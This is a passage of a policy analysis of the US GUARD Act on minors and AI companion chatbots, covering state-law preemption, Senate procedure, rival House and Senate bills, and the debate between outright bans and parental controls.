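Under that approach, the bill also became less likely to override the states' reminder rules when the committee dropped its 30-minute reminders, because the states' three-hour reminders are weaker than that requirement but stronger than having no reminders.

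Adam's Law should be fairly easy to reconcile with the GUARD Act because it exempts companies from most of its duties if they exclude minors, and it can't require anything that violates federal law. Age checks are more likely to cause conflict. Eichen and Leong explain that a California law will require operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. The GUARD Act would accept this signal for an AI companion only if the age came from verified identification. A company could therefore comply with the California law by using a signal based on a typed birth date and still violate the GUARD Act.

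### Efforts to override state AI laws

Many technology companies want one national standard instead of state rules. Ambrose warned in August 2026 that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could create a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many companies will have to follow the overlapping but different laws of California, Oregon and Washington.

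A company could meet all the fixed intervals in MultiState's comparison by reminding minors every hour and adults every three hours, though it would have to know which users were minors or send everyone hourly reminders. Differences in definitions, age checks and lawsuits are harder to reconcile. The GUARD Act would add another set of rules because it preserves the stronger state laws.

Congress has so far resisted a general override of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, who later cosponsored the GUARD Act, had proposed removing it.

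President Trump then tried to limit state regulation with an executive order in December 2025. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, the ABA Journal reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. The order also required officials to propose legislation that would override state AI laws, except those that protect children's safety. That exception doesn't prevent the task force from challenging state child safety laws in court.

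A White House framework from March 2026 endorsed parental controls and protections for minors against sexual and self-harm content, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The administration therefore seems less hostile to child-safety rules than to state AI regulation in general. State legislators have kept legislating without waiting for Congress. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, told reporters she would prefer a consistent national rule but that "we can't wait."

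As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general law overriding state AI rules. The House KIDS Act has its own preemption clause. If Congress passed a broader override, section 7(e) would not necessarily protect the states' chatbot laws, because it limits only the effect of the GUARD Act.

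## What has happened since the vote, and the rival bills in Congress

The full Senate had apparently not voted on the GUARD Act by early December 2026, seven months after the Judiciary Committee approved it. The bill will die on January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. The House has passed a children's online safety bill, and a second Senate committee has approved another. Both would give parents more control over how their children use chatbots, rather than ban minors from AI companions as the GUARD Act would.

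### Seven months on the Senate calendar

The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11. Britt had asked the leaders of both parties for a floor vote, but they do not appear to have scheduled one.

The bill's main sponsors spent much of the autumn on other AI legislation. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That bill was S. 2938, which would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley called for a law making technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of Hawley's party and the White House.

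On November 16, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill that takes up one of Jane Doe's requests. It would stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force cases about online harm to minors into arbitration. Hawley's subcommittee discussed forced arbitration the next day at a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, testified that a right to sue that leads only to secret arbitration is "a right in name only."

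The "NDAA" in that headline is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes one nearly every year, so senators often try to attach bills that have no floor time of their own. A proposed package of amendments to the Senate's version includes the STOP CSAM Act, another Hawley and Durbin bill. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services that knowingly or recklessly promoted the abuse or hosted images of it. Victims could recover their actual damages or a fixed $300,000, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026).

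Neither account of the defense bill mentions the GUARD Act. Negotiators from the two chambers had not published their final text by December 5, and EFF expected a vote in the week of December 7. They could still add the GUARD Act, but there was no sign that they would.

### How the Senate could still pass it

The quickest route is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the Senate to pass the bill at once and it passes unless another senator objects. Shortly before the election recess, Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require social media platforms to take care to prevent certain harms to minors. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

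The GUARD Act could easily meet the same fate. Its unanimous committee vote does little to prevent that, because the 78 senators who aren't on the Judiciary Committee, including Paul, have never had to vote on the bill. KOSA also passed its committee unanimously.

If someone objects, the majority leader can use cloture, the Senate's procedure for ending debate. At least 16 senators must sign a petition, and the Senate votes on it on the second day of session after they file it. Limiting debate requires 60 votes, and opponents can still use up to 30 more hours afterward. The leader may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and once to finish it, so a determined opponent can make even a popular bill take a week or more of floor time.

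The bill would probably need new supporters to reach the 60 votes required for cloture. It has 20 sponsors, and 22 senators voted for it in committee, but nine senators are in both groups, so 33 have publicly supported it, 27 short of 60. Many others might vote for it, but the majority leader would have to spend a week of a short December session to find out, and the House would still have to pass the bill.

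If this Congress ends before the bill passes, the sponsors can reintroduce the same text in January. It would get a new number and go back to committee, and the 22-0 vote would have no formal effect. Durbin, a cosponsor who voted for the bill, is retiring and could not vote for it again.

### The House version

Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced the House companion, H.R. 8623, on the day of the Senate markup. It follows almost all of the Senate bill's original text, which the committee replaced that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) would require age checks for every AI chatbot, define AI companions by their design and keep the 30-minute reminders. It also keeps the original criminal offenses, the lower $100,000 penalties and the Attorney General's subpoena power.

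The House bill lacks the committee text's severability clause and its ban on certain foreign age-checking contractors. The two versions have the same short title, including the year 2026, so a reader has to check the bill number to tell them apart.

The criticisms that the committee addressed, such as EFF's warning about homework helpers, still apply to the House bill.

The House sponsors describe their bill differently in *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. Moore says the bill would protect minors from chatbots that "mimic romantic and social companionship", which fits the companion ban. Foushee says that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots", which goes beyond any version of the bill. The announcement also says that the criminal penalties are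 for companies that let minors use AI companions with sexual content, but the bill's sexual offense covers every AI chatbot, and a second offense covers encouraging suicide, self-injury or violence.

The simplest way for the chambers to agree on one text would be for the House to pass the Senate's bill. A House committee could also replace the text of H.R. 8623 with Hawley's substitute, as the Senate committee did with his original. If the chambers passed different versions, they would have to negotiate a compromise and vote again.

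As of early June, congressdocket listed no action on H.R. 8623 since its referral to two House committees, Judiciary and Energy and Commerce. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, sponsored a rival House bill.

### The KIDS Act

Guthrie's bill is H.R. 7757, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. His committee combined 12 bills into it and approved it in March on a party-line vote. On June 22, Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, released a compromise, and the House passed an updated version a week later by 267 to 117.

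House leaders used a fast-track procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes and got 267.

Most of the KIDS Act is about social media, games and privacy. Its chatbot provisions come from a bill called the SAFE BOTs Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), if companies "know or should have known" that a user is a minor, they would have to tell the user that the chatbot is an AI system. Chatbots would also have to offer resources in response to prompts about suicide. According to Axios's *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, the version the committee approved in March required chatbots to advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting and barred them from posing as doctors or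 therapists.

The bill would also require parental controls for chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). But it would not stop a 15-year-old girl from having a chatbot boyfriend. The chatbot would have to tell her that it was artificial, and her parents could limit her use if they knew about it.

The KIDS Act quickly met opposition in the Senate, where Blumenthal, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Maria Cantwell of Washington objected to its treatment of social media. They want platforms to have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. The House bill would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on a list of dangers, a standard its critics consider too weak. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes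 the House*, noted reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Senate.

That dispute has little to do with chatbots, but it affects the GUARD Act because a compromise on children's online safety would be an obvious place to put chatbot rules. Members of each chamber call the duty of care a red line, and the two chambers are unlikely to reach a compromise while they disagree about social media.

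### The CHATBOT Act and the votes of August 5

The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, approved its own package on August 5. The package contained four proposals, covering addictive design as well as chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. One of them was KOSA, which Blackburn and Blumenthal lead. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the committee voted unanimously to send KOSA to the Senate floor.

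The committee's chatbot bill, the CHATBOT Act, centers on "family accounts". It would require AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to create accounts through which parents could manage their child's access to chatbots and use of them, and to add new privacy safeguards, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026).

Two Senate committees have approved different approaches within about three months, each without a dissenting vote. The Judiciary Committee's bill would take the decision about AI companions away from parents, while the Commerce Committee's would give parents an account to manage. Some senators have supported both approaches, including Cruz, who voted for the GUARD Act in April, and Blackburn, who cosponsored it.

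The two bills could also coexist. The GUARD Act would keep minors away from companions, and family accounts could apply to the general-purpose chatbots that minors could still use. The bills conflict only when a parent wants to let a child use a companion, which the GUARD Act would not allow.

### The SAFE KIDS Act and the Kim-Husted bill

John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) on June 23. Schiff had voted for the GUARD Act eight weeks earlier. Like the GUARD Act's companion ban, their bill responds to concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support and companionship. But it would set up a federal framework that requires chatbot companies to prioritize child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*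 (2026).

On July 30, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill that combines parental safeguards with limits on companion chatbots. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. This is close to California's approach in Adam's Law. Teenagers could still talk to a chatbot that plays a detective or a study partner, but the company could not let it play a romantic partner.

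A narrower proposal from Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, would stop children from using AI as a therapist and promote education about using AI safely, according to *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist* (Arcand, 2026).

### Age checks, liability and state laws

| | GUARD Act, committee text | GUARD Act, House version | KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors and AI companions | Banned | Banned, with a broader definition of a companion | Allowed |
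| Age checks | For AI companions | For every AI chatbot | Not explicitly required |
| Parents' role | None | None | Controls over a child's chatbot use |
| When a company is responsible for a minor | When an age check identifies one | When an age check identifies one | When it knew or should have known the user's age |
| State laws | Keeps those at least as protective | Keeps those at least as protective | Keeps stricter ones |

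The KIDS Act doesn't order anyone to show ID, but a company that "should have known" a user's age can be liable even if it never asked. Joe Mullin, a policy analyst at EFF, argues that companies will therefore collect more information about age before anyone sues them, using driver's licenses, face scans or software that analyzes behavior. Many of those checks could apply to people who use ordinary chatbots, who would not face them under the GUARD Act's committee text.

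Family accounts raise a similar problem. An account that a parent sets up protects a child only while the child uses it. If a 14-year-old can open a second account by typing an adult's birth date, the company needs some way to detect it. The company may also need to verify that an adult who claims to be a child's parent is telling the truth. Parental controls can reduce the number of people who must prove their age, because a parent could vouch for a child, but the company still needs to find out which users are children.

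Under the GUARD Act, a company could face civil penalties even if it didn't know it had broken the rules. The KIDS Act's chatbot duties depend on what the company knew or should have known, so a company could defend itself by showing that it had no reason to suspect a user was a child. KOSA's duty of care would be tougher, but it covers social media platforms and might not reach a stand-alone companion app like Character.AI.

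The June compromise moved the House toward the GUARD Act's position on state laws by changing the KIDS Act so that states could keep stricter rules. Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still pass and enforce stronger laws. Adam's Law in California, with its time limits and audits, would probably count as stronger than the KIDS Act's chatbot provisions. As with the GUARD Act, a court might still have to decide whether a state law qualifies if it is stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

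### The case for letting parents decide

ITIF makes the fullest case for parental control. It argues that teenagers differ in maturity and objects that the GUARD Act gives parents no way to register an account for their child. Ambrose would add industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children keep tools that help them.

The argument is strongest when a parent has thought carefully about the decision. Suppose the mother of a shy 16-year-old tries a companion app herself, reads its safety policy, and decides with her son's therapist that he should use it to rehearse conversations. She plans to monitor his use and end it if he becomes attached to the app. The GUARD Act would still require the company to refuse him. The ban's supporters would have to argue that such cases are rare, or that an exception would be too easy to abuse.

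The argument is weaker when applied to what teenagers in general would lose, because the main evidence of benefit is AI companion users' own reports about their social skills.

### EFF's objection to both approaches

EFF opposes the GUARD Act, but it also rejects parental control by law as the alternative. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), it accepts that parents, teenagers and schools face hard questions about when to use AI, and that Congress should examine them, but objects that a single federal system of supervision would make the same choice for every household.

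A family account works well when the parent is attentive and the child trusts them, but it could work badly for a 17-year-old who wants to ask a chatbot how to leave a violent home, or who is gay and has not told a hostile father. Some parents also prefer to talk to their teenagers about AI rather than monitor them. The strength of EFF's objection depends on what the law would let parents see and change. A one-hour daily limit is much less intrusive than a control that shows a parent every message.

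This objection applies even more strongly to the GUARD Act, because a ban leaves families no choice about AI companions. EFF's position is consistent, but it leaves less room for laws that protect children from chatbots before harm occurs.

### The reply that attentive parents were not enough

Supporters of the ban respond by citing the families' experiences. Jane Doe had set up parental controls, and Juliana Peralta's parents learned about her chatbot conversations only after her death. These parents cared, but they did not know what the chatbots were saying or that chatbots could say such things.

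Supporters can also point to Common Sense Media's tests, in which ChatGPT's parental alerts failed. Parents who relied on those alerts would have been worse off than parents who knew they had none.

This evidence shows that the controls available so far have been inadequate, but it doesn't show that better ones would fail. Doe's controls evidently did not reveal her son's conversations with Character.AI. A law could require alerts, require testing of whether they work, and penalize companies whose alerts don't. No one has yet shown how well such alerts would work, because no large chatbot company has had to meet a federal standard for them.

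The outcome also depends on what happens when a parent does nothing. Suppose 100,000 minors try to use AI companions, and half of their parents turn on the available controls. If the controls are optional, the other 50,000 minors use companions without supervision. If a company must refuse every minor until a parent approves, those 50,000 get no access, just as under a ban. Some minors would get past the age check under either a complete ban or a consent rule.

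A strict consent rule would therefore protect children with inattentive parents about as well as the GUARD Act would. The two would differ for children whose parents said yes. Some of those parents would have good reasons, and others would agree without reading the request. Supporters of the ban have focused on showing that voluntary controls failed, and have said much less about why a rule requiring active consent would fail too.

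### Where companies, advocates and the White House stand

The technology industry opposed the GUARD Act before the markup. Hawley told Fox News that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry." According to Roll Call, Amy Bos of NetChoice called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" and warned that companies would have to build "honeypots" of sensitive personal data for criminals to steal. Bos spoke before the committee narrowed the bill. The warning about stolen data still applies to AI companions, but no longer to every chatbot.

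OpenAI supported Adam's Law in California, which relies on default settings and parental controls. This is some evidence that large companies can accept rules that let them keep teenage users. OpenAI's support doesn't show that the rules are weak, since the law also provides for audits and private lawsuits. But a company with millions of teenage users has an obvious financial reason to prefer supervision to a ban.

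The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Young People's Alliance and the Alliance for a Better Future were among the groups that endorsed the House version of the GUARD Act. Janet Kelly, who runs the Alliance for a Better Future, argued that chatbots need safeguards because one product can act as a tutor, confidant and therapist around the clock. The American Association for Justice also supported the bill. It represents trial lawyers, and the bill might help the state lawsuits they bring for injured families.

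Some of the same advocates have attacked the KIDS Act. At a briefing that the National Center on Sexual Exploitation organized on the day of the House vote, law professor Mary Graw Leary said social media companies wanted to escape any duty to design safe products. Free-speech groups object that the KIDS Act goes too far. Carolyn Iodice of FIRE said it would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet". Congress would face a First Amendment dispute even if it chose parental controls over a ban.

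The White House's position on the GUARD Act is less clear. Its March framework endorsed parental controls, which fit the KIDS Act better than a ban. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that the White House was expected to support the compromise on that bill, possibly in return for help with a later law to override state AI rules. If there was such a deal, the KIDS Act, which preserves stronger state laws on children's safety, could help to pass a bill that removes state laws on other AI risks.

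In September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation with burdensome regulation. Both were responding to a debate about AI in general, not about children and chatbots. But the GUARD Act must pass the House and then get Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Neither man has given the bill's sponsors much reason to expect help before January 3.
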